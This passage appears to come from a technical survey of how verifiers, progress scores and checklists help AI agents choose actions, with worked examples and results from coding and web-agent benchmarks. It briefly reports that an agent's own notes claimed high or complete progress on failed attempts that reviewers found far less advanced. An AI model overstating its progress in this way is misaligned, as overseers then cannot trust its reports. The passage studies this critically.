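On the 202-issue subset, MiniMax solved 68.48% of issues without a verifier. With Score Only, it solved 72.28% (146 issues) when the gate sent 0.47% of steps to a comparison, and 67.16% (136 issues) when the verifier compared candidates at every step. Both setups used the same model and the same kind of score. The size of the gap between them is uncertain because the subset consists of issues with unusually variable outcomes, and the runs without a verifier had a spread of seven issues. The gap is still several times larger than any between the three trained versions with MiniMax on the full benchmark.

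Zou and colleagues suggest that the training candidates were too easy to tell apart because they came from different models and near-duplicates had been removed. At run time, all candidates come from one agent and may differ only slightly. A verifier that recognises a clearly bad action can be useful as a gate but still do harm when it has to choose between three similar commands at every step.

An earlier experiment in the same paper used MiniMax to judge its own candidates, with one run per setting. The agent solved 380 issues at 2.32 times the usual cost when it compared five candidates at every step. It solved 383 at 1.29 times the cost when it compared them only in the closing phase, when it was about to declare the work finished. Comparing them at every fifth step led to 375 solved issues, slightly fewer than the average of 377 without a verifier. The differences in issues solved are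 within the normal variation between runs, but the difference in cost is clear.

One of the paper's case studies shows why the closing phase might deserve attention. In four attempts at a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, MiniMax found the right repair each time and its checks passed. In two of the attempts, it then restored or left out a file the repair needed and submitted a patch that failed. Labelling that last clean-up "bad" would have been enough to flag the problem, and a detailed score on the earlier steps would have added little because those steps were fine.

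The largest change in the study came when the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was asked for varied alternatives. It solved 351 issues with three candidates (26 fewer than without a verifier) and 346 with five (31 fewer). The request for alternatives seems to have disrupted the agent's work. Its behaviour diverged most from its usual pattern as it moved from exploring the code to repairing it.

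Agents can also verify their work after finishing an attempt. Zou and colleagues had each agent choose among three of its own finished attempts using *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a method based on fine-grained scores. With MiniMax, this solved 75.85% of tasks, fewer than any of the selective step verifiers, at 3.5 times the usual cost. With DeepSeek, it solved 74.30%, the same as the two-stage checklist, but at 4.19 times the usual cost, compared with 1.13 times for the checklist.

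### The same choice with and without a checklist

Zou and colleagues also describe in detail one decision about a bug in cookiecutter, a tool that creates software projects from templates. One of its functions is meant to identify whether a web address belongs to a repository that uses Git or Mercurial, two systems for tracking changes to code, but it wrongly classifies two Mercurial addresses as Git. The project's tests also require that GitHub addresses without the ending ".git" still count as Git and that unrecognisable addresses cause an error.

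Three versions of the teacher scored five possible next actions. The first saw only the actions, the second also saw the result of running each one, and the third saw the results and wrote a checklist before scoring.

| Proposed action | Actions only | With results | With results and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rewrite the file; unknown addresses count as Git | **0.74** | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| B. Rewrite the file; unknown addresses cause an error | 0.43 | **0.89** | 0.26 |
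| C. Test some unrecognisable addresses | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| D. Test the two reported addresses again | 0.21 | 0.22 | **0.84** |
| E. Print patterns found in several addresses | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Only the last two columns isolate the effect of the checklist, because the teachers in those columns had the same evidence. The checklist changed their verdicts, lowering B from 0.89 to 0.26 and raising D from 0.22 to 0.84.

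B's low score is well founded because B would reject valid GitHub addresses without ".git". The teacher with results but no checklist missed this flaw, but the teacher that saw only the actions identified it without a checklist. That second teacher also identified that A would leave some tests failing and still gave A the highest score, so its problem was how much weight to give a flaw it had identified.

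The high score for D is more doubtful. Zou and colleagues treat D as the correct choice because both rewrites were risky and D changes nothing. But the agent had tested the same two addresses a few steps earlier and got the wrong answer, "git", for both. The two teachers without a checklist called D redundant for this reason. The teacher with the checklist wrote that it was unclear whether the code still needed a change, and its criteria included avoiding broad edits in case the code already worked. The checklist made the teacher more cautious, which was right for A and B. Whether repeating a test was the best way to be cautious is debatable, and a single case can't show how often a checklist helps.

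### Feedback helps when it adds information

When the agent itself receives the evaluation, a critique could help because it adds information or simply because it is in words.

*Seq@K* (2026) partly separates the effect of the feedback's form from the effect of the information available to the critic. It measures how many of the requirements that an agent missed on its first attempt are met in its best later one. On one of its benchmarks, DKR, telling the agent only that it had failed helped about as much as letting it start again with no feedback. Written critiques were no better when the critic hadn't seen the grading criteria, but when it had, the agent fixed many more of the missed requirements.

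The effect of feedback also depends on what the agent can find out for itself. In *Seq@K*'s coding tasks, two weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, gained little from being told only that an attempt had failed. Their success within five attempts changed by at most 3.3 points compared with independent retries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited because it could work out why its code had failed. The effect may differ for single steps, since these evaluations covered whole attempts and a step verifier has less of the outcome to judge from.

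More text can also add information from other attempts. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model a critique of its failed answer, either alone or with its other failed answers to the same problem. The critique had the same form in both conditions, but adding the other answers raised the share of problems solved within four tries from 27.6% to 30.4%.

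A better critic can make a large difference when the form of its evaluation stays the same. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) tested a small critic with six coding agents, before and after training the critic. Each run with a critic started from the same first steps as the run without one, which removes some chance variation. Fine-tuning on examples raised the share of tasks solved by 1.2 to 14.4 percentage points over the untrained critic, depending on the agent. Further training on preferences added 0.6 to 5.0 points.

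A fair comparison between critiques and scores also has to account for computation, since writing a critique and acting on it takes extra text. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which trains critics to advise an agent in words, states that its results don't show that text is better than scores in general. Showing that would require testing both with the same procedure and compute budget.

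### Why training is different

Studies of training are tempting evidence on this question, because many of them compare binary and detailed rewards directly. But a reward does a different job from a run-time verdict. In a common method called GRPO, the model produces a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

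Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group.

*SEVA* (2026) identifies a problem with using binary rewards to train a model to check whether sources support a claim. When an answer needs several correct parts and the model rarely gets them all right, a binary reward usually gives no signal. For example, if an answer has three parts and the model gets each right with an independent probability of 0.2, it gets all three right with probability 0.008. A group of eight answers then contains no success 0.992⁸ = 94% of the time. If each part earned its own reward, all eight answers would get zero only 0.5% of the time.

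Ranking eight bad candidates rarely helps an agent at run time. In training, the slightly better ones show the model which direction to take.

*SEVA*'s detailed reward also changes which answers score higher. It gives 0.63 to an answer with good reasoning and the wrong conclusion, and 0.28 to one with poor reasoning and the right conclusion. This may be sensible in training, because it discourages lucky guesses. But a verifier that used the same scale to select actions would rank a well-reasoned wrong action above a poorly reasoned right one.

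Developers can also handle uninformative groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward, by dropping them from training instead of using a finer evaluation. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*. They use a model that gives each attempt a success label and a progress score from 0 to 1. They base the reward on the label, with a small bonus for finishing a successful attempt in fewer steps, and use the progress score only as a consistency check. They don't test whether the progress score would have made a better reward.

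Binary rewards for single steps can also work well. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent with a verifier that approves or rejects each candidate action. In a controlled comparison on the WebVoyager benchmark, the untrained agent succeeded on 27.5% of tasks. Training with rewards for matching a reference action raised this to 34.7%, and training with binary verdicts instead raised it to 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the verifier.

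One verifier approved about half of all actions and the other more than 70%, so as gates they would have interrupted the agent at very different rates. The difference mattered little in training because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score. Either verifier therefore pushes the agent towards the actions it approves. If a strict verifier approves four of eight actions, the approved actions end up 0.5 above the average and the rest 0.5 below. If a lenient one approves six, the approved actions end up 0.25 above and the rest 0.75 below.

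He and colleagues argue that, for a similar reason, training tolerates a verifier's errors better than best-of-N selection does. Each training update combines many verdicts, whereas in selection a single wrong preference decides which action the agent executes. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compares two training runs rather than comparing training with selection. The argument also applies only to errors that vary from case to case. If a verifier consistently approves the cheapest hotel room regardless of the refund policy, the agent will learn to book it even when training averages over thousands of verdicts.

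## Do progress scores pick better actions?

A progress score helps an agent choose better actions only if it distinguishes between the actions available at the same step. In one direct test on simulated household tasks, agents that chose by progress score completed about 31% of tasks on average, compared with 21% for agents that chose at random from the same number of candidates. The test did not include a verifier that labels actions good or bad, so it shows that progress scores can help, but not that they work better than binary labels.

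### Three quantities called progress

The simplest meaning of progress is the share of the task done. If a task has m subgoals, the share after step t is

P(t) = (number of subgoals verified after step t) / m.

A second meaning is the chance of eventual success, which researchers call value. Q(s, a) is the probability that the agent completes the task if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s), the value of the situation itself, is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one.

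The third meaning is the change in that chance due to one action, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the hotel task has five subgoals: set the city, set the dates, select a suitable room, enter the guest details and confirm the booking. The agent has done the first two and is equally likely to take any of three actions (the values are invented).

| Candidate action | Share after it | Value | Advantage |
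|---|---|---|---|
| Click the €139 rate with free cancellation | 0.6 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Open the cancellation policy | 0.4 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Click the €118 non-refundable rate | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

The situation's value is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.60. Value and advantage rank the candidates identically, because the advantage subtracts the same 0.60 from each. Adding 0.3 to every score wouldn't change the ranking either, because only the gaps between candidates at the same point affect which one the software executes.

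The share also picks the €139 rate. But if the agent hadn't proposed that click, the share would have given the same score to viewing the policy, which is harmless, and to making a booking that breaks the user's instructions.

### Correct steps that don't raise the score

Looking up information often completes no subgoal, so the share of completed subgoals doesn't change. Undoing an error can lower it. If the agent has chosen the €118 rate and filled in the guest form, three of the five subgoals are complete. Going back to the list of rooms clears the form and reduces the share from 0.6 to 0.4, although it is the right action.

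A necessary detour can also look like a bad step. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, and argue from it that a verifier needs to measure advantage as well as value. However, an accurate value would already credit the login, since the agent can't post without it. The example is a better argument against scores that measure distance from the target page.

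Value has a different problem, which is that it can change when the agent learns something new. If the agent opens the cancellation policy and finds that neither rate is refundable, the chance of success might fall from 0.60 to 0.20, even though opening the policy was sensible. Xi and colleagues calculate the advantage as the change in value from one step to the next, which is valid under their assumption that actions have predictable results. When a page can contain surprises, the change reflects both the quality of the action and what the agent happened to find.

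In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured the share of subgoals completed in real attempts. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, code-hosting and map websites. Reviewers counted a subgoal only if the recorded pages or actions supported it. They recorded a negative change when the agent left a correct state or overwrote a valid entry. They didn't treat harmless exploration as an error just because the share stayed flat.

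The agent, GPT-5.5, also kept notes with its own estimate of progress. In 102 failed attempts, it claimed at least 80% progress 18 times and 100% seven times. Reviewers checked 40 failures that had used all 25 permitted actions. Their highest verified progress averaged 56.2%, and none reached 100%. The two groups are different, so these figures don't measure how much the agent overestimated, but they are a reason not to rely on its estimates.

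According to the notes, the first two actions added 23.6 and 19.0 percentage points on average, while the sixth added only 4.2. A score based on the share of work done therefore gives little information about many later steps, even though those steps can still decide the outcome. The most common cause of failure, in 32 of the 102 attempts, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. The share of work done stays the same whether a scroll is part of such a loop or is about to reveal the right product.

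### The best results for finer scores

Fine-grained scores have done best at choosing among finished attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, the method that Zou and colleagues applied to whole coding attempts, shows a language model two attempts and has it score each on a 20-level scale. The software then averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of taking the most likely one.

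For example, suppose the model rates two attempts on a five-level scale. It gives the first a 90% probability of a 5 and a 10% probability of a 4, and the second a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4. A judge that returns the most likely level gives both attempts a 5, while the weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6. The single level is a garbling, in Blackwell's terms, of the full set of probabilities, so the averages can use information that the judge discards.

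The method repeats each evaluation eight times and averages over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It chose from five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and from three per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Best possible selection |
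|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. Terminal-Bench 2 has only 89 tasks, so a gain of 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from different models, and the best model solved 76.8% of the tasks alone. Using that model for every task would have achieved a third of the gain without a verifier.

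These results combine several changes, but *LLM-as-a-Verifier* also tests them separately on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using one criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4%, depending on which one, and using all three gave 78.3%.

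The main advantage of the finer score is that it breaks ties. With one evaluation per pair, a judge that returned whole levels tied 26.7% of pairs, while the weighted averages never tied. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* illustrates this with two attempts to speed up a database query, evaluated 100 times:

| Scoring method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely of 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
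| Weighted average of 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average of 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Much of the jump from 12 to 77 comes from breaking ties. The coarse judge tied 88 times in 100, and breaking those ties at random would pick the right attempt about 56 times (12 + 88/2). Averaging the levels raises that to 69, and using more levels raises it to 77. However, the coarse judge never picked the wrong attempt, while the finest score did so 23 times. The finer score is better for software that has to choose one attempt, but the coarse one might be better for software that can ask for more evidence when two attempts tie.

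Selecting a single step is harder, because the verifier has less to judge from and the candidates tend to be more alike.

### A clock would pass the usual test

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also presents its score as a measure of progress during an attempt. The evidence is the rank correlation between the step number and the score, which is 1 if every score is higher than the one before. On Terminal-Bench 2, the correlation averaged 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones.

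A clock that returns the step number would get a perfect 1 on both. It would also be useless for selection, because all candidates at step 7 would score 7. Any score can be written as

score(t, a) = b(t) + d(t, a),

where b(t) is the average score of the candidates at step t and d(t, a) is how far action a is above or below it. Selection depends entirely on d. If b rises steeply enough, the correlation is perfect whatever d is. The reverse can happen too. A verifier that ranks the candidates perfectly at every step, but whose average score jumps around from step to step, would have a low correlation.

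The correlation can penalise an accurate score. Suppose an agent's true progress over six steps is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mistake at the fourth step. A verifier that gave these numbers would have a correlation of 0.71, lower than the clock's. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) identifies this problem in robotics, where the measure originated, and compares predictions with targets that allow for mistakes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calculates the correlation only on clean, successful attempts, and separately tests whether the score drops and recovers around a retry.

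The high correlation on failed attempts, 0.769, is a warning sign. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes scores on failing attempts as largely flat, which is compatible with a high rank correlation because rank correlation ignores the size of each increase. Changing the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would leave the correlation the same. For the same reason, the correlation can't support the description of the score as a "calibrated estimator of task progress".

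Tests in robotics suggest that progress scores can track elapsed time rather than the state of the task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a model's score rises while a recording plays backwards. It also finds that models can score forward progress well and still respond poorly when the robot undoes its own work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots. Scores given during an attempt followed elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task, but the best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select among them.

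Still, the correlation may be some evidence of a verifier's quality. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* compares four methods on robot recordings, and they rank in the same order by correlation with time as by accuracy at choosing the better of two recordings. The top method has a correlation of 0.966 and an accuracy of 87.4%, and the bottom one has 0.565 and 74.7%. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, and choosing between whole recordings isn't the same as choosing the next action. A direct test would compare candidate actions at the same step.

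### Predicting the remaining work

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTG*, ran such a test. They measure progress by the work that remains, counted as the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agent has yet to generate before it finishes. If nᵤ is the number of tokens in action u and the attempt has T actions, numbered from 0, the label before action t is

TTG(t) = nₜ + nₜ₊₁ + … + n_{T−1}.

Ye and colleagues trained a small model on recorded attempts by several agents to predict, from the history so far, whether the attempt will succeed and how many tokens remain. For a successful attempt whose four actions take 300, 200, 100 and 50 tokens, the labels for tokens remaining are 650, 350, 150 and 50. Failed attempts get a failure label and no token count.

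The labels from any one successful attempt count down even after a pointless action, so the method relies on comparing different attempts. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that, starting from the same situation, good actions leave less work on average than bad ones.

One example from the paper shows that the trained model does more than count down. An agent had to send a text message through an online service. After it looked up the service, the prediction fell from 1,200 tokens to 770. The agent guessed an account number and the message failed to send, which raised the prediction to 980. Repeating the same request raised it to 1,200. The agent then checked whether the sender's number could send text messages, and the model predicted failure. That check was reasonable, so the prediction seems to reflect the state of the whole attempt as much as the latest action.

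Progress scores agreed only weakly with human judgments of individual steps. Ye and colleagues counted a step as good if the predicted work fell and as bad if it rose. These labels matched the human ones for 56.91% of the steps that people had not labelled neutral, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.83% for simply prompting a model.

Predicting the final outcome instead of the remaining tokens gave 54.86%, and predicting the number of remaining steps gave 54.73%. Predicting the outcome did better than predicting tokens on GAIA, a set of research questions (60.96% against 52.19%), but worse on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks (53.57% against 60.84%).

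The score was more useful for choosing actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The software tried each one in a separate copy of the environment, and the model predicted the remaining work from the result. The software then executed the action with the largest predicted reduction in remaining work. Ye and colleagues compared this method with the agent's usual behaviour and with a random choice among four proposals, using agents of four sizes. The table shows success rates in household settings seen in training and in new ones.

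| Agent | Setting | Usual behaviour | Random choice | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | seen | 10.00% | 11.43% | 17.14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | new | 12.69% | 12.69% | 20.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | seen | 27.86% | 31.43% | 44.29% |
| Qwen3-4B | new | 25.37% | 26.87% | 43.28% |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 20.00% | 24.29% | 34.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | new | 14.93% | 14.18% | 26.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | seen | 30.00% | 27.14% | 37.14% |
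| Qwen3-14B | new | 15.67% | 18.66% | 26.87% |

The progress score beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by 5.7 to 16.4 percentage points. A score based only on the number of steps taken would have done no better than random choice, because all four candidates came from the same step. With about 140 tasks per setting, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Some individual gaps are therefore uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear.

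The experiment gave the verifier an unusual advantage, though. The software tried every action first, so the verifier had the results when it scored them. If an agent looking for a mug proposed opening four cupboards, the software could check all four and then open the one with the mug. A binary verifier given the same results might also have recognised the right cupboard.

Few real tasks let an agent preview the results of its actions this way, especially when an action is irreversible, such as a non-refundable booking. Seeing the results first can also mislead a verifier that scores the chance of success. If one candidate action reveals that no room is refundable and another reveals nothing, the verifier may score the second higher, even though it leaves the agent uninformed.

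### Training on changes in value

Researchers had already scored steps in mathematical solutions by how much each step changed the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied beam search, in which software keeps several partial solutions, extends each with a few possible steps, and retains the best results.

Beam search compares steps from different starting points, so ranking them by value and by advantage can give different results. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step has the higher value, but the second has the higher advantage. If the search could keep only one solution and the estimates were accurate, the first would be the better choice. Setlur and colleagues argue that a search with many steps left should also explore solutions that are improving, and they rank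 steps by a weighted sum of value and advantage.

They measure the advantage for a different solver, which they call a prover. A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can succeed after almost any step. One type of prover samples K solutions and succeeds if at least one is correct. If the original model succeeds with probability Q after a step, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. For two steps with Q = 0.1 and Q = 0.3, this gives:

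| K | After the weaker step | After the stronger step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A moderately strong prover doubles the gap, while a very strong one almost removes it. K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32 in experiments with the smallest of three models. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome verifier. It was also about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search using value alone.

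Xi and colleagues brought the idea to agents. Their verifier still returns one number, an estimate of value, which they call promise. The advantage, which they call progress, enters only through training. If eₜ is the error in the estimate at step t, the training loss is, apart from constant weights,

eₜ² + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)².

The second term penalises errors that change from one step to the next. This can help selection because two candidates at the same point share the previous step. If the verifier scores that step and both candidates 0.2 too high, it still ranks the candidates correctly.

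This varied between tasks. The table gives a 3-billion-parameter agent's scores with the widest beam search on a simulated online shop, a simple grid world and a crafting game based on Minecraft.

| Verifier | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM led by a wide margin in two of the three environments and was roughly level with the value-only verifier in the third. The value-only verifier lacks the advantage term, but it was also trained differently, on labels that gave every step the final result of its attempt. When Xi and colleagues removed only the advantage term from AgentPRM, performance dropped.

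AgentPRM includes one comparison with binary training labels. A step's binary label was 1 if any of 16 agent runs from that step succeeded, and 0 otherwise. AgentPRM's usual labels can take intermediate values because they combine the final result with the verifier's own estimates for later steps. In the widest beam search, the verifier trained on the usual labels scored 76.0 on WebShop, against 70.5 with binary labels. On BabyAI, the scores were 89.8 and 88.3.

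This particular binary label loses a lot of information. If the agent has a 20% chance of success after a step, at least one of 16 runs succeeds 97% of the time, so the step almost always gets the same label as one with an 80% chance. Requiring at least half the runs to succeed would separate the two, but Xi and colleagues didn't test that. The two sets of labels also came from different samples of attempts, so the finer labels may not explain the whole 5.5-point gap on WebShop.

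## Do checklists pick better actions?

Checklists have helped verifiers pick better actions on web tasks, but the benefit depends on who writes the checklist and who judges it. In the most direct test, a verifier that was harmful without a checklist made almost no difference with one. A verifier trained to use checklists raised an agent's success rate by 11 percentage points. A later verifier that compares two actions and picks the better one scored even higher, but it also differed in its training, criteria and test tasks.

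### From subgoals to a score

*Web-Shepherd* first turns the user's instruction into a list of subgoals, usually three to five. The subgoals are deliberately coarse so that the list doesn't tie the agent to a particular order of clicks. For example, setting two filters counts as one subgoal, "filtering".

When the agent proposes an action, the verifier reads the page, the earlier steps and the agent's reason for the action. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then marks each subgoal "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". Subgoals that earlier steps completed still count as "Yes". The software takes the probability the verifier gives to each mark and calculates

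score = (1/L) × sum over the L subgoals of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)].

It averages the scores from five evaluations of the same action and executes the candidate with the highest average.

For the two room rates on the hotel site, the subgoals might get these values (invented):

| Subgoal | Click the €139 rate | Click the €118 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Lisbon on the right nights | 0.96 | 0.96 |
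| Choose a suitable room | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Enter the guest details | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Confirm the booking | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The 0.88 could come from a probability of 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.16 for "In Progress". The right action scores higher, but a gap of 0.48 on the subgoal that matters shrinks to 0.12 in the score.

*Web-Shepherd* compares ways for a verifier to express its judgment. Its test set, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o-mini ranked the correct action first on 33.5% of steps when it could mark subgoals only "Yes" or "No", and on 40.7% when it could also use "In Progress". The trained 8-billion-parameter verifier reached 67.4% when actions were scored by its marks alone, and 79.2% when they were scored by the probabilities of those marks. With marks alone, a four-item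 checklist can produce only nine different scores, so candidates can easily tie. Averaging the probabilities over five evaluations raised accuracy to 86.1%.

Finer scales didn't help every model, however. Without a checklist, GPT-4o did better on all four parts of the benchmark when it rated actions from 1 to 5 than when it sorted them into helpful, neutral and unhelpful, but Qwen-2.5-VL-72B did better with the three classes on two of the four parts.

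### What the checklist added

The main test of task success used WebArena-Lite. The software sampled the agent 20 times at each step, kept the five most frequent actions and let the verifier choose among them.

| Verifier | Checklist | GPT-4o-mini as agent | Tasks | GPT-4o as agent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.64% | 39 | 31.52% | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | no | 15.75% | 26 | – | – |
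| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | yes | 24.24% | 40 | 26.67% | 44 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | yes | 32.12% | 53 | 36.97% | 61 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | yes | 34.55% | 57 | 39.39% | 65 |

The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 13 fewer tasks with the prompted verifier than with no verifier when the verifier had no checklist. That version was prompted to give a single rating from 1 to 5, so the comparison is between an overall score and a checklist. Adding the checklist increased the number of completed tasks by 14, for a net gain of one task over using no verifier. When GPT-4o was the agent, the same small verifier made results worse even with a checklist.

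Training the verifier made a larger difference than the checklist did. The 8B version of Web-Shepherd solved 17 more tasks with GPT-4o-mini than the prompted verifier, although both used checklists. Some of the gain over the unaided agent may come from sampling several actions and keeping the five most frequent. The experiment didn't measure this effect separately by choosing randomly among those five.

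The paper also trained two reduced versions of the 3B verifier, one without a checklist and one with a checklist but no written feedback. Both ranked actions substantially worse on WebRewardBench than the full version. This is better evidence for checklists than the comparison of prompts because all the versions were trained, but it measures ranking rather than completed tasks.

The choice of training examples mattered about as much. The agent completed 24.85% of WebArena-Lite tasks when the verifier was trained on one wrong action for every correct one. Training on four wrong actions for every correct one, without changing the form of the verifier's output, raised the rate to 32.12%.

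A stronger agent gained nothing from a prompted checklist. The agent in *WebOperator* runs on GPT-4o and checks its actions for errors before executing them. It solved 83 of 155 WebArena-Lite tasks when it generated one action per step, and 82 when it generated several and GPT-4o scored them against a checklist. Results on individual sites changed more, rising from 11 to 16 of 26 tasks on the map site and falling from 15 to 12 of 35 on the site for managing an online shop. These shifts can't be attributed to the checklist because the number of actions generated per step also changed.

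### Using the checklist as feedback

*Web-Shepherd* also tested whether the agent could use the evaluation to improve an action. If an action scored lower than the one at the previous step, the agent received the verifier's reasoning and the marks for each subgoal, but not the score. It could revise the action up to twice, as long as the score kept rising. The software then executed the highest-scoring version.

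When GPT-4o-mini revised its actions using feedback from the 8B verifier, its success rate rose from 23.64% to 27.88%, or from 39 tasks to 46. Choosing among five candidate actions with the same verifier solved 57 tasks. This gap doesn't show that feedback is worse than selection, because the two methods had different numbers of actions to choose from. The revision test also included some selection, since the software kept the best of up to three versions.

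The rule for requesting a revision is also questionable because, as with progress scores, a correct step can lower the score. For example, going back to fix the wrong room rate might trigger a request to revise the action that corrects the mistake.

### Who writes the checklist, and who judges it

A verifier needs to write a useful checklist and then apply it correctly. WebRewardBench partly separates these abilities by giving verifiers either a reference checklist or their own. The table shows how often each verifier ranked the correct action first. The first three rows come from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on real websites.

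| Part of the benchmark | GPT-4o, no checklist | GPT-4o, own checklist | GPT-4o, reference | Web-Shepherd 8B, own checklist | Web-Shepherd 8B, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 28.8% | 39.4% | 46.5% | 80.3% | 82.4% |
| Cross-website | 26.4% | 32.4% | 52.0% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Cross-domain | 33.6% | 36.9% | 51.3% | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| WebArena | 37.7% | 34.8% | 53.6% | 94.2% | 95.7% |

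GPT-4o gained 16 to 26 points with the reference checklist. With its own checklist, it gained only 3 to 11 points on the Mind2Web parts and lost 3 on WebArena. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the checklist contained rather than from having one. An agent on an unfamiliar website would have no reference checklist.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which model does the judging. With the same reference list, GPT-4o was right about half the time and the trained verifier at least 80% of the time. In a separate test in *Web-Shepherd*, better lists made the ranking more reliable, but the verifier's own ability still limited reliability, even with a reference list.

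The three most frequent errors fit this picture:

- The verifier misjudged what an action would do. In one case it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the save button.
- It misread the current page, often by overlooking what earlier actions had changed, and so led the agent to repeat itself.
- It wrote a checklist for features the website didn't have, such as a filter or a section for customer reviews.

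Only the last of these is a fault in the checklist itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with checklists, describes other such faults. Suppose the instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A checklist that asks whether the text is engaging adds a condition that the instruction didn't set. If a single question asks whether the text mentions Paris and has three bullet points, you can't tell from a "no" which condition failed. A checklist can also omit a condition or split one into too many items.

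When a checklist score is an average, splitting a requirement into several items gives it more weight, because every item counts equally. Suppose the hotel checklist has one item for free cancellation and three for the dates (arrival, departure and number of nights). An action that satisfies all the date items but books a non-refundable room scores three out of four.

### When one item decides

Even a good checklist can weaken the signal when most of its items don't distinguish between the candidate actions. Suppose a list has five items and the €139 and €118 rates differ on only one, free cancellation. The verifier judges every item for both actions, and each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

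On the cancellation item, both judgments are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which favours the €139 rate. Exactly one is wrong with probability 0.18, which produces a tie, and both are wrong with probability 0.01. If the software looks only at this item and splits ties at random, it picks the better action with probability

0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

It could also compare the totals for all five items. On each of the other four, both actions deserve the same mark, but they get different marks when exactly one of the two judgments is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Half of these errors give the worse action the higher mark. Across the four items, the actions tie with probability 0.518. The worse action leads by exactly one point with probability 0.206, and by two or more with probability 0.035. The better action has the same chances of leading by these margins.

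If the cancellation item is judged correctly for both actions, the total still picks the better one with probability

0.518 + 0.206 + 0.035 + 0.206/2 = 0.862.

The last term is for ties, which arise when the other items cancel out the one-point lead. If the cancellation item is tied, the choice is a coin flip. If both of its judgments are wrong, the better action wins with probability 0.138. Overall, the result is

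0.81 × 0.862 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.138 = 0.789.

The four irrelevant items reduce the success rate from 90% to about 79%. With eight irrelevant items, it would be about 73%.

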